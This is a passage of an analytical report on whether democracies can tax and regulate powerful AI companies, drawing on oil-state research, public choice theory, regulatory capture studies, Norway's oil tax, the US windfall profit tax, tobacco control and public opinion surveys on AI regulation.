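One objection is that democracies already spend heavily on people who will never repay it, such as pensioners, because those people vote. Drago and Laine could answer that pensioners live in a country that still needs its workers and soldiers, and nobody knows whether the right to vote would survive without that need. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because a state that neglected its schools and courts might lose the engineers and reliable contracts on which AI development depends, at least until AI could replace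 those too.

### The evidence from oil states

Both arguments rely on rentier states, which get their income mainly from abroad, for example from oil, rather than from taxing their own people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Ross rated each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the rating with the state's fuel exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic the state had been before. Oil wealth alone lowered the rating of a country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points.

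Ross also found that governments that got more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, and that this accounted for about 17% of oil's effect. This supports the idea that people who pay taxes demand a say in government. But his measure included corporate as well as personal taxes, so a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits could score high on it.

Oil-rich countries may also have differed from others before anyone found oil. A standard remedy is to compare each country with itself over time. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made such comparisons with data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hinder democracy.

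Andersen and Ross reworked the same data and found that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without substantial oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross think the gap opened because, in the 1970s, governments seized oil profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies.

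AI today looks more like the earlier period, since private firms own the models and governments take a modest share of the profits. A very heavy AI tax, or the transfer of half the companies' stock to a public fund, might lead to something like the later period. Even then, the studies mostly show that oil helps dictatorships survive, not that it destroys democracies. Ross saw no discernible harm from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States. Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped because it already had a strong democracy and a capable civil service when it found oil.

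Drago and Laine also compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. So even a ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may spend money on them, perhaps for fear of revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil because oil runs out and never replaced the police. If AI does replace the police, the history of oil may understate the risk.

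### What the companies need from governments

AI companies depend on governments too. They need electricity, transmission lines and land, which Van Nieuwerburgh considers as important to AI's expansion as better models and chips. They usually need permits to build, and often a regulated utility's agreement to connect to the grid. They rely on courts to enforce contracts and protect trade secrets, and on customs officials to let in imported equipment. They may also need export licences to install advanced American chips abroad.

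A company's threat to leave is therefore weaker than it sounds. Data centres can't move, and a company that abandons one still owes money to its lenders. It can quickly copy a model to another country, but it needs computers there to run the model, and it may struggle to serve customers from a country their own government distrusts. A threat to build the next data centre elsewhere is more realistic, but it works better against a county or an American state than against the federal government, which can apply the same rule nationwide.

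This leverage is sometimes divided among different parts of government. Congress can pass an AI tax, but a county may control the building permit, a state commission the electricity rates and the Commerce Department the export licence. A county that badly wants the jobs may approve a project while Congress is still debating the tax. A president has more immediate leverage through contracts and licences, and can often use it without a vote in Congress.

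## The case that the regulating government is the danger

A president who can withhold contracts and licences without a vote in Congress can use that power to make an AI company obey the law, but also to make it serve him. The constitutional branch of public choice theory is mainly about this danger. Its founder, the American economist James Buchanan, agreed with Stigler that officials pursue their own aims. He was more interested in the limits people should put on government before a political fight begins than in who wins it.

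### How many people should have to agree

Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out this approach in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person choosing how many members of her community, k, must agree to a decision, before she knows which side she will be on in later votes. If k is small, a few people can impose taxes and rules on everyone else, and she will often be among the losers. This harm falls as k rises and disappears at unanimity, because no decision can then pass without her consent.

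But agreement also becomes harder to reach. In their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that the cost of deciding rises sharply near unanimity. A small coalition can replace a member who asks for too much, but when a decision needs everyone, each member can demand the whole gain in exchange for her vote. The best k minimizes the sum of the two costs.

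Suppose the community has 100 members, the harm she expects is 100 − k, and the cost of deciding is k²/100. She then minimises

100 − k + k²/100.

If k votes are required, requiring one more reduces the harm by 1 and increases the burden of deciding by about k/50, so the best k is 50. For someone who fears the government more and gives harm 1.5 times as much weight, the best k is 75.

| Votes required | Harm | Cost of deciding | Total | Total with harm weighted 1.5 |
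|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 99.01 | 148.51 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| 75 | 25 | 56.25 | 81.25 | 93.75 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a bare majority, except that a threshold of exactly 50 percent would let two halves of the community pass contradictory laws. They expected people to want higher thresholds for decisions that change property rights, because people can lose so much from them. On that view, a law that took half of the AI companies' stock should need many more votes than a law that made them report accidents.

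The model is also relevant to whether the government should act at all. Suppose leaving AI companies alone would cost the more fearful person 96. She would want regulation only if the threshold were between 60 and 90 votes, because her total cost is above 96 outside that range. If leaving them alone cost her less than 93.75, she would prefer no regulation under any voting rule.

### Whether a high threshold protects everyone

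If a new law needs 75 of 100 votes, 26 members can block it, while existing law needs no votes to continue. Critics object that this favours the status quo, and Munger and Vanberg accept in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (2021) that such rules break May's neutrality condition.

This objection is serious for AI because existing US law leaves companies largely free to build and release models, and the people who bear the risks never consented to them. Rae (1975) argued in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that no political system can give everyone a right of consent, since people have to live with a government's inaction as well as its actions. He remarked that a strict rule of consent would entitle him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while someone else's sick child went unfed.

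Buchanan and Tullock accounted for such costs. They weighed private harm in deciding whether the government should act, and they counted agreements that people never reach as part of the cost of deciding. The best threshold therefore depends on the size of these costs. If blocked safety laws add k/2 to the fearful person's costs, her best threshold falls from 75 to 50. Someone who thinks AI could kill millions of people would add far more than k/2, and would want the lowest threshold that doesn't produce contradictory laws.

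Their other answer was compensation. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the book, they suggest that people living near a smoky factory could pay its owners to install cleaner equipment, a deal everyone might agree to. By the same logic, the public could pay AI companies to accept safety tests. But this assumes the companies have a right to release untested models, which their critics dispute.

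Munger and Vanberg reply that anyone who rejects agreement as the test of a legitimate change needs another standard, and Buchanan doubted that there was one. But existing law didn't get unanimous agreement either. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard complained, in a passage republished by the Mises Institute, that the unanimity rule supports the status quo, whatever it is. A high threshold for changing the law would make a bad licensing law as hard to repeal as it was to pass.

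The argument also depends on people not knowing whether a rule will help or hurt them. That may be roughly true of a threshold for all taxes, which could last for generations, but not of a special threshold for AI taxes, because the companies already know they would be paying.

### A government that takes all it can

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Brennan and Buchanan assumed that elections hardly restrain how much money a government tries to raise. They modelled the government as a monopolist that raises as much revenue as the constitution allows. They treated this as a worst case to guard against, quoting David Hume's advice that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave.

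Economists usually favour broad tax bases, because people can't easily avoid the tax by changing what they do. Brennan and Buchanan saw a danger in this, since a greedy government can take almost everything through a tax that nobody can avoid. They wanted citizens to choose a base just large enough that

αR = G,

where R is the most revenue the government can raise from it, α is the share it spends on things citizens want, and G is the amount they want spent on those things.

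Suppose citizens want $10 billion a year for retraining workers and expect only 40% of any new tax to reach it. They need $25 billion in revenue. Suppose also that the government can tax only certain AI services, which have $100 billion in sales before the tax, and that each percentage point of tax reduces those sales by $1 billion. A rate of t% then raises t(100 − t)/100 billion dollars, which peaks at $25 billion when the rate is 50%. A government that takes as much as it can therefore collects the amount citizens wanted. If the tax covered everything the companies earned and they had no way to avoid it, the government could take far more and still waste 60% of it.

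This reasoning counts against the tax on economic rent that many economists recommend. A company can't reduce its bill under such a tax by doing less business, and Brennan and Buchanan would see that as a reason not to trust a government with the tax.

They also wanted general rules, which treat similar taxpayers alike. For example, two AI companies might each earn $10 billion in a country, and one might leave if its tax rate exceeded 10%, the other if its rate exceeded 40%. The government could collect $5 billion with separate rates but at most $4 billion with a single rate. A general rule also makes it harder for officials to threaten one company with a special tax, but it gives less protection to the industry as a whole. *Toward Authentic Tax Reform*, the book's summary chapter, points out that equal treatment does not stop a government from confiscating everyone's money.

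That chapter even defends loopholes, if citizens write them into the rules in advance to give taxpayers a way to avoid the tax. A government that adds loopholes later can combine them with high rates to collect as much as possible from each group.

The US government does not seem to have tried to maximise revenue from AI companies so far. It has not adopted a special tax on them, even though polls suggest that one would be popular. Brennan and Buchanan could reply that their rules protect against a worse government. But under those rules, if AI put millions of people out of work, the tax in the example would still raise no more than $25 billion, and companies would have a strong incentive to move their sales into services that the tax didn't cover.

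### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976, the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalls his surprise that many of them already knew it, and that some companies feared he would get rid of costly rules.

He explained this with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because people who wanted alcohol on Sundays had to buy it from them. The two groups didn't have to meet, and the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. Regulators were content too, because a simple ban is easy to enforce and leaves them few chances to make mistakes. Anyone who wants to repeal such a law has to overcome opposition from both groups.

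The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI, as Fortune (2023) reported. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, while the bootleggers are large companies that want rules to keep out competitors. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he could also stand to gain from the argument.

An AI executive can sincerely fear the technology and also seek an advantage from regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to Congress in 2023 that the government license AI models above a certain capability. Mises Wire's *Cronyism and Regulatory Capture*, a libertarian commentary, describes such proposals as bids for government privilege, but accepts that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, truly fears that AI could destroy civilisation.

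A rule may be good even if its supporters' motives are entirely selfish. Closing bars on Sundays might reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profit from it. A more useful test is whether another rule would protect the public as well without shutting out competitors.

### Licensing and smaller companies

A licence that costs $10 million a year in tests and paperwork would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that brings in $50 million. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) calls this kind of barrier a compliance moat. A tax may do less damage to small firms. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a tax would build on accounts and procedures they already have, while a new regulatory regime might force them to hire consultants.

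The R Street Institute argues that established AI companies have a strong motive to seek such rules because competition threatens their profits. It also warns that these companies' experts can help lawmakers define categories of developers and users in ways that shift costs onto other firms. It would rather leave most oversight to insurers and voluntary standards bodies, which would lose business if people stopped trusting their judgement. But a customer's trust in an insurer does little to help other people whom the customer harms with an AI model.

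So far there is little sign that regulation has shut out new AI developers. An OECD brief reports that their number has grown while prices have fallen, and the R Street Institute itself puts the quality-adjusted fall at about 80% since 2023. This is weak evidence, because governments had imposed few of the licensing rules that critics fear. However, a company that can afford the chips to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested. Entrenchment is a greater danger when a law also covers universities, small developers and firms that adapt someone else's model.

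Supporters of safety rules answer that a law can exempt such groups. California's 2025 law exempts developers below its computation threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes duties that grow with a model's capability, along with free compliance software and supervised trials for start-ups.

These thresholds weaken the argument that safety rules necessarily entrench large companies, but they need to be kept up to date. As chips get cheaper, a small developer may cross a computation threshold without building anything unusually dangerous, and better training methods may let another build a dangerous model while staying below it.

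### Rewards, threats and control

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator poses risks besides industry capture. Officials with wide discretion could favour political allies or use safety as an excuse to take control of a useful technology.

ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026), a commentary from a free-market foundation in Liechtenstein, argues that the US government has begun to capture AI companies. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model Claude for autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced that he was having the company designated a risk to the military supply chain. The government had previously used that label only for firms with ties to hostile states. OpenAI soon signed a rival agreement that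 allowed use for any "lawful purpose". Anthropic sued, and by late May a California court had temporarily blocked a ban on using Claude, though an appeals court in Washington seemed likely to uphold the designation.

ECAEF expects most AI development to remain private in name while the state controls its strategic uses. It sees a resemblance to China, where the Communist Party has committees inside major firms, but notes that Western companies can still sue and Western parliaments can still change the law.

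The case supports the fear of arbitrary power, but it is a poor argument against passing an AI law. The government used existing powers over procurement, and months later it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models, neither of which required a new AI regulator. A statute that specified what a company must do and when officials may act against it could have left them less room for threats, although a vague licensing law would have given them more.

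Amodei similarly says, in remarks quoted by the newsletter mtslive, that people who equate regulation with capture underrate "the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes". The newsletter adds that if the state doesn't regulate, companies still decide which models are safe to release, each by its own standards. Voters have even less control over those decisions.

### Limits on the government's power

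Uniform rules are one remedy for favouritism, but they can be wasteful when they treat different cases alike. Yandle describes a rule that required petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack. Each plant could have achieved the same reduction much more cheaply under a single target for the whole site. An AI law that required the same tests for a recipe assistant and a model that can break into computers would repeat this mistake. A law can instead apply one standard of acceptable risk to every company and let the tests vary.

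Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a law. They worked well for US airline regulation, which had protected established airlines from competition. Congress set a date for closing the agency in charge, and the agency closed on schedule at the start of 1985. But an expiry date also gives opponents a second chance to defeat a popular law by doing nothing. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 although polls showed most Americans wanted to keep it. A safety rule for AI companies could lapse in the same way, so an expiry date suits special powers and exemptions better than basic duties.

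In 1978, California voters approved Proposition 13, which limited the property tax to 1% of a property's value and required two thirds of the state legislature to approve new taxes. The limit has lasted, as its supporters hoped. But during a budget crisis in 2009, Republicans with little more than a third of the seats blocked further tax increases, and the state paid some of its bills with IOUs. Under a two-thirds rule for AI taxes, the companies would need to win over far fewer legislators to block a tax.

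Earmarking a tax for a specific purpose may reassure people who expect the government to waste the money. Since 1956 the United States has put most of its federal fuel tax into a highway fund, which paid for most of the interstate system. Even a government that only wants revenue has a reason to spend this money on roads, because better roads lead people to buy more fuel. An AI tax earmarked for retraining would not create the same incentive, since it would bring in money whether or not the retraining worked. Earmarked revenue can also fall short of what is needed. Congress has not raised the fuel tax since 1993, and since 2008 it has repeatedly added other money to the highway fund.

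A company can go to court when officials exceed their powers. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them, and the government returned them. A president who tried to take over an AI company without authority from Congress would face that precedent. But courts can also block measures that elected majorities have passed. In 1895 the Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax, and supporters of the tax did not secure a constitutional amendment allowing it until 1913.

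## The case that democracies can govern powerful industries

Defenders of democracy think control over powerful industries usually comes the way the American income tax did, after a defeat and years of further campaigning. Their argument requires politicians who can lose their jobs, rival groups with a reason to expose one another's favours, and another vote after a bad one. It doesn't require Rousseau's general will, or even a consistent majority ranking of policies. Even if federal licensing, state rules and no rules would each lose a majority vote to one of the others, opponents can still campaign against a party that lets AI companies do serious harm.

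### Competition for office

The American economist Donald Wittman made the boldest version of this argument, first in a 1989 article and then in *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995). In the book, he claimed that nearly every reason to think economic markets are efficient also applies to democratic politics.

Suppose a government does AI companies a favour worth $1 billion through a rule that costs everyone else $3 billion. A challenger could promise the companies $1 billion in cash instead, which would leave them no worse off and save everyone else $2 billion. The incumbent therefore has a reason to drop the rule before a challenger notices it. Becker expected pressure from the losers to limit such waste. In Wittman's account, ambitious politicians also look for waste that they can offer to remove.

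Wittman also doubted that organised interests could easily fool voters. He pointed out that everybody knows the Defense Department exaggerates the need for defence spending, so people discount what it tells them. A voter who knows nothing about model testing can still be wary when an AI company calls it useless, and can check where the groups she trusts stand.

This argument does more to rule out waste than to rule out favours, because in the example the public still pays the companies $1 billion. A voter who discounts everything the companies say will also ignore them when they are right.

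### Whether voters' mistakes cancel out

Wittman's argument allows for ignorant voters as long as their mistakes cancel out. If 100,000 of a million voters know which candidate has the better AI policy and vote for her, and the other 900,000 choose at random, she gets about 550,000 votes and wins easily. But if 56% of those 900,000 vote for her opponent, he wins by 504,000 to 496,000.

In his 2006 Cato Unbound essay *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, a summary of his 2007 book, Bryan Caplan argues that voters' errors lean in the same direction. In one survey, 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest items in the federal budget, while 14% named Social Security. In another, 47% of the public said "too many immigrants" was a major reason the economy wasn't doing better, while 80% of economists said it was no reason at all. Differences in income, job security, race and gender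 explained only a little of the gap between economists and the public.

Caplan doesn't think Downs's rational ignorance can explain this. He thinks people hold some beliefs because the beliefs feel good, and that a mistaken opinion about immigration does almost no harm to the person who holds it. He would leave more decisions to markets and suggests giving a council of economists the power to strike down laws.

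*Reply to Caplan* (Wittman 2005) disputed that voters' factual errors show they are irrational. People's average guess was that foreign aid took 10% of the budget when it took about 1%, but nobody can guess below zero, so wild guesses pull the average up. Someone who dislikes foreign aid would probably still want less of it after learning the true figure, so she loses little by not checking. Consumers also spend large sums on useless remedies, yet economists call them rational because they buy less when prices rise. Wittman proposed judging voters the same way, by whether they turn against a policy as its cost goes up. He expected them to pass this test but did not report results from it.

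Caplan is right that a majority that votes for a harmful policy imposes it on everybody, whereas a person who buys a useless remedy mainly hurts herself. He would probably distrust the popularity of AI taxes, because he counts the public's fear of labour-saving change among its mistakes. His method is less helpful on safety rules, because it compares the public's views with experts', and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

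### Quiet and noisy politics

Voters can't punish a politician for something they never hear about. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject few voters follow. Managers mostly got the rules they wanted, which Culpepper attributed to skilled lobbying and deferential legislators rather than campaign donations. He explains that a party would have gained hardly any votes by mastering takeover law and fighting the managers over it.

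Managers had a much harder time on executive pay, which makes people angry. Culpepper's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, concludes that business loses influence over an issue as its salience, the attention voters give it, rises. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, Mark A. Smith examined well over two thousand issues and found that the US Chamber of Commerce tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. This is more encouraging than Gilens and Page's results, though the Chamber takes positions mainly where business is united, and those issues tend to attract attention.

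But public attention helps the public only if it has some policy content. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) worries about populist politics that attracts attention but has little to do with policy, and about voters who no longer get the same news as one another.

He also notes that large technology companies increasingly act alone instead of through business associations, which can help a government. When British ministers made clear after the financial crisis that they would force large banks to restructure, each bank fought over its own problems and stopped defending their shared interests. Frontier AI companies have different products and investors, so a determined government might divide them in the same way.

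### Who pays and who benefits

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the politics of a policy depend on whether its costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. This report adds the AI examples below to his scheme.

| | Many people benefit | A few benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people pay** | Majoritarian politics: a token tax that companies pass on to users, to fund a dividend for everyone | Client politics: tax breaks for data centres |
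| **A few pay** | Entrepreneurial politics: a levy on AI profits, or compulsory testing of frontier models | Interest-group politics: payments from AI companies to publishers whose work they use |

Olson and Stigler described client politics well but had more trouble explaining entrepreneurial politics, in which a scattered public defeats an organised industry. Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* lists the closing of tax loopholes as an example of entrepreneurial politics. Wilson thought such a victory needs an entrepreneur who can rouse an inattentive public.

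Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, describes how the campaigner Ralph Nader put pressure on Congress without organising American consumers. He labelled votes as for or against consumers, newspapers repeated the labels, and legislators began to fear that a challenger would use them. Environmental groups copied him with a list of the "Dirty Dozen" in Congress. Reformers of the 1960s and 1970s also knew that public attention would fade and that agencies tended over time to favour the companies they supervised. They therefore wrote strict deadlines into environmental laws and gave citizens the right to sue, which kept up the pressure after news coverage declined.

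Companies have sometimes supported regulation that benefits them, as bootleggers did in Yandle's account of Baptist-backed bans on Sunday liquor sales. American makers of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came to support the treaty restricting CFCs once they saw that scarcity would raise their profits. Congress later taxed those profits away. So a legislature can accept a company's help in passing a rule without letting the company keep the resulting profits.

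According to DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, the legal scholar Peter Schuck found a gap in Wilson's scheme, which is that often nobody knows who will bear the costs or receive the benefits. That is true of most AI policy, and it leaves room for persuasion. An AI company that faces a levy will want small businesses to believe that they'll end up paying it. Swiss business associations used a similar tactic against an inheritance tax, calling it a killer of small and medium-sized firms. Culpepper notes that this message helped turn the public against the tax, although Swiss voters had been willing to defy business over executive pay.

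### Evidence of capture

A regulator that sides with an AI company may have been captured, or the company may have been right. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars have been much too quick to assume capture. They want anyone who alleges it to give an account of the public interest that others can challenge, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry, and show that the industry sought the change and did enough to have caused an appreciable part of it. Stigler, by contrast, inferred a law's purpose from who gained by it.

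Regulators can make decisions that help an industry without improper pressure from it. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and scholars long saw this as a favour to existing stations. But David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had put improper pressure on the commission. Listeners and equipment makers had also wanted the decision.

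Capture also comes in degrees. Let B be a rule's benefits, K its costs and C the further loss caused by industry influence. The rule is still better than nothing if

B − K − C > 0.

If an AI testing law has benefits of $10 billion and costs of $4 billion, and lobbying wastes another $3 billion, the public is still $3 billion better off. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If lobbying instead wastes $7 billion, the law does net harm, which they call strong capture. They suspect that strong capture is rare, so proof of industry influence would more often be a reason to repair an AI law than to abolish it.

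Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard of proof may miss real cases of regulatory capture. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the standard exceptionally demanding and notes that they could hardly name a case that meets it without controversy. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the purposes written into statutes to measure the public interest. That would help detect capture in an agency that neglects an AI law, but not in a legislature that never passes one.

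Moss and Carpenter report in *Conclusion* that US public health agencies with their own scientists have been more independent of industry than the bureau that oversees gun dealers. They recommend public comment on draft rules, review by courts, and staff whose job is to argue against the agency's own view. Dividing oversight among several regulators makes it harder for an industry to win them all over, but in a very technical field it can leave each regulator with too few experts. Because government has so few AI specialists, concentrating them in one agency may be safer than spreading them across several.

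### Norway's oil tax

Norway at first taxed oil companies like any other business, at about 50% of profits. After the price of oil quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, the government proposed an extra tax, arguing that the windfall belonged to the nation. The companies said they had a binding agreement from 1965, and the government answered that one parliament could not fix tax rates for later ones. Chevron then refused to apply for new areas, and Amoco cancelled a field for which it had already ordered equipment, but parliament still passed the tax almost unanimously in June 1975 (Gjerde, *Tax protest from Amoco*).

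| Year of change | Top rate on oil profits |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 75.8% |
| 1980 | 85.8% |
| 1986 | 80.8% |
| 1992 | 78% |

The threats were of the kind Lindblom described, and some were real. The cancelled field remains undeveloped, but it was marginal, and companies kept investing in the rest of the Norwegian shelf. When oil prices collapsed in 1986, the government cut the rate by five percentage points but kept the tax. The combined rate has stayed at 78% since 1992, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, under both Labour and Conservative prime ministers.

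According to Norskpetroleum's *The petroleum tax system*, ordinary company tax now takes 22% of profit, and a special tax takes 71.8% of what remains, or another 56% of the original profit. Companies can deduct their investments from the special tax immediately, and the state refunds the special tax value of any loss. This resembles the design that Przeworski and Wallerstein recommended, in which the state shares the cost of investment as well as the profit.

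Collecting the tax took skilled officials. An oil company can shift profit out of Norway by selling oil cheaply to a foreign affiliate, so a government council sets a "norm price" based on the market. Amoco's subsidiary instead borrowed nearly all its money from its American parent (only 1.7% of its capital was equity) and deducted the interest. The tax authorities refused part of the deduction, and in 1989 a court made the company pay the disputed NOK 130 million.

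The Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) put the state's net income from oil and gas at about NOK 664 billion in 2025 and projected 686 billion for 2026. Norskpetroleum's *The government's revenues* forecast 373 billion from taxes in 2025 and another 239 billion from the state's own shares in oil and gas fields. The money goes into a fund that parliament set up in 1990, and since 2001 governments have aimed to spend no more than the fund's expected real return. ArcticToday's *Norway raises oil gas revenue forecast to 78 billion for 2026* (2026) reports plans to spend NOK 579 billion from the fund in 2026.

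Norway has also made concessions to oil companies. During the pandemic in 2020, parliament let them deduct 124% of new investment from income subject to the special tax, then charged at 56%. Together with the deduction from ordinary company tax, this meant the state bore about 91% of the cost of a new field but took only 78% of its income. Ignoring delays, a field that cost 100 and earned 90 would have lost 10 before tax and made the company about 11 after tax. Parliament made the relief temporary and later reduced it, but it covered projects for which companies submitted plans by the end of 2022.

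### The American windfall profit tax

The United States tried something similar in April 1980, as President Jimmy Carter was phasing out price controls on domestic oil. Despite its name, the windfall profit tax was based on price rather than profit. It took up to 70% of the difference between a barrel's selling price and a base price that rose with inflation. At the top rate, if the base price was $15, the tax was $10.50 on a barrel sold at $30 and 70 cents on one sold at $16. Revenue could therefore fall almost to zero if the oil price dropped close to the base price, even while companies kept selling oil.

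The US government expected its 1980 windfall profit tax on crude oil to raise $393 billion by 1990, because forecasters assumed that oil prices would keep rising. Prices fell instead, and the Congressional Research Service later estimated that the tax had raised about $80 billion by 1988. Companies could deduct the tax from their taxable income, so the Treasury gained only about $38 billion. The Service also estimated that the tax reduced domestic oil production by between 1% and 8%.

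Congress passed the windfall tax on oil over the industry's objections, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in 1983. But Congress cut the rate on newly discovered oil in 1981, and in 1988 it repealed the tax, which by then brought in almost nothing and still required paperwork. Repeal was sensible because the law was badly designed, but it left no windfall tax in place when prices recovered. In June 2008, with oil above $130 a barrel, a bill that included a new one won 51 votes to 43 in the Senate, short of the 60 it needed.

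### Tobacco in the United States

American cigarette companies held off strong regulation for decades. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, confirmed the link in 1964. In 1965, about 42% of adults smoked. Congress then required a mild warning on packets but barred the states from requiring a stronger one. It banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971.

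The tobacco companies' position weakened in the 1990s. State attorneys general, beginning with Mississippi's in 1994, sued them for the cost of treating sick smokers, and company documents revealed how much they had known about the dangers of smoking. But the industry could still win in Congress. In June 1998, after the industry had spent about $40 million on advertising, a bill to raise the price of cigarettes by $1.10 a pack got 57 of the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate.

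In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to restrict their advertising and pay about $206 billion over 25 years. Smokers supplied much of the money, because the companies immediately raised prices by 45 cents a pack. The states spent only a small share of the money on preventing smoking. Because the payments shrink when cigarette sales fall, the settlement also gave the states a financial stake in the industry they had sued.

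Congress finally gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009, with the support of Philip Morris, the largest US tobacco company. By 2022 fewer than 12% of adults smoked. Dickinson, who prefers to control AI through existing law rather than new statutes, could point out that lawsuits achieved what Congress would not. But anyone who argues that democracies correct their mistakes also has to count the harm done before they do. The Surgeon General's office estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since its first report on smoking.

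### Which conditions hold for AI companies

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, but they suggest what a government needs if it is to control a powerful industry.

| | Norwegian oil tax | US windfall profit tax | US tobacco control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something fixed and measurable to tax or regulate | Yes | Yes, but its price collapsed | Yes, packs sold to the public |
| Lasting attention | Yes | No, it faded as prices fell | Yes, though it took decades to prevail |
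| Organised opponents | Cross-party support and a state oil company | Few once prices fell | Health groups, lawyers and state officials |
| Capable agency | Yes | Yes, with a complicated law | No agency with full powers until 2009 |

An AI company's data centres are as hard to move as an oil field, but it can shift its profits between countries. Norwegian officials can set a norm price for taxing oil because traders buy and sell similar oil every day. No such market exists for the right to use a frontier model, so officials would find it much harder to decide what a foreign subsidiary should pay its parent for that right.

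AI gets more attention than takeover law ever did, and accidents could renew that attention. Research that Moss and Carpenter cite found that US mine inspectors became stricter after well-publicised disasters. But relying on this is risky because the rules arrive after the disaster. The tobacco precedent therefore offers little reassurance to people who expect AI to cause sudden and irreversible harm.

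The AI industry's opponents include safety groups, unions and publishers, though they want different things. In the tobacco lawsuits, states had a common target and could add up what they had spent treating smokers. Harm from an AI model is usually harder to trace to one company.

Governments can do most about the last condition. Norway set up a petroleum directorate and a state oil company in 1972, three years before it passed the special tax, so it had engineers who could check what the foreign companies told it. A government could likewise hire its own AI specialists before it agrees on a tax or a licensing law.

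Norway had another advantage, which few governments will have with AI. Its oil lay under its own waters, and many of the companies that paid the tax were foreign, with few Norwegian voters to defend them. The United States has legal authority over the leading American AI companies, but their employees and many of their shareholders are American voters. Most other democracies could tax those companies with less opposition at home, but they have legal authority over much less of what they would want to tax.

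## Whether the public wants one thing on AI

Norway's parliament passed its oil tax almost unanimously, and public opinion on AI looks nearly as one-sided when pollsters ask whether there should be more rules. The table compares the Annenberg survey with surveys by Pew Research Center, Gallup and Quinnipiac University in the United States, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, and by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG in 47 countries. The Quinnipiac figures come from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

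| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Will the government go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough 58%, too far 21% |
| Ada Lovelace and Turing, late 2024 | 3,513 UK adults | What would make you more comfortable with AI? | Laws and regulation 72% |
| Melbourne and KPMG, winter 2024–25 | About 48,000 people | Does AI need regulation? | Yes 70% |
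| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it fast with fewer rules? | Keep rules 80%, develop fast 9% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 US adults | Has the government done too much or too little to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, too much 8% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | Do you support independent safety standards even if they slow development? | Support 86% |

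The questions differ too much to show a trend, but the side that wants rules leads on all of them. In the United States, that side led under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. KPMG sells advice on complying with AI rules, so it has some interest in finding public demand for them. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants America to stay ahead of China in technology, which if anything gives it the opposite interest.

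### Who asks, and how

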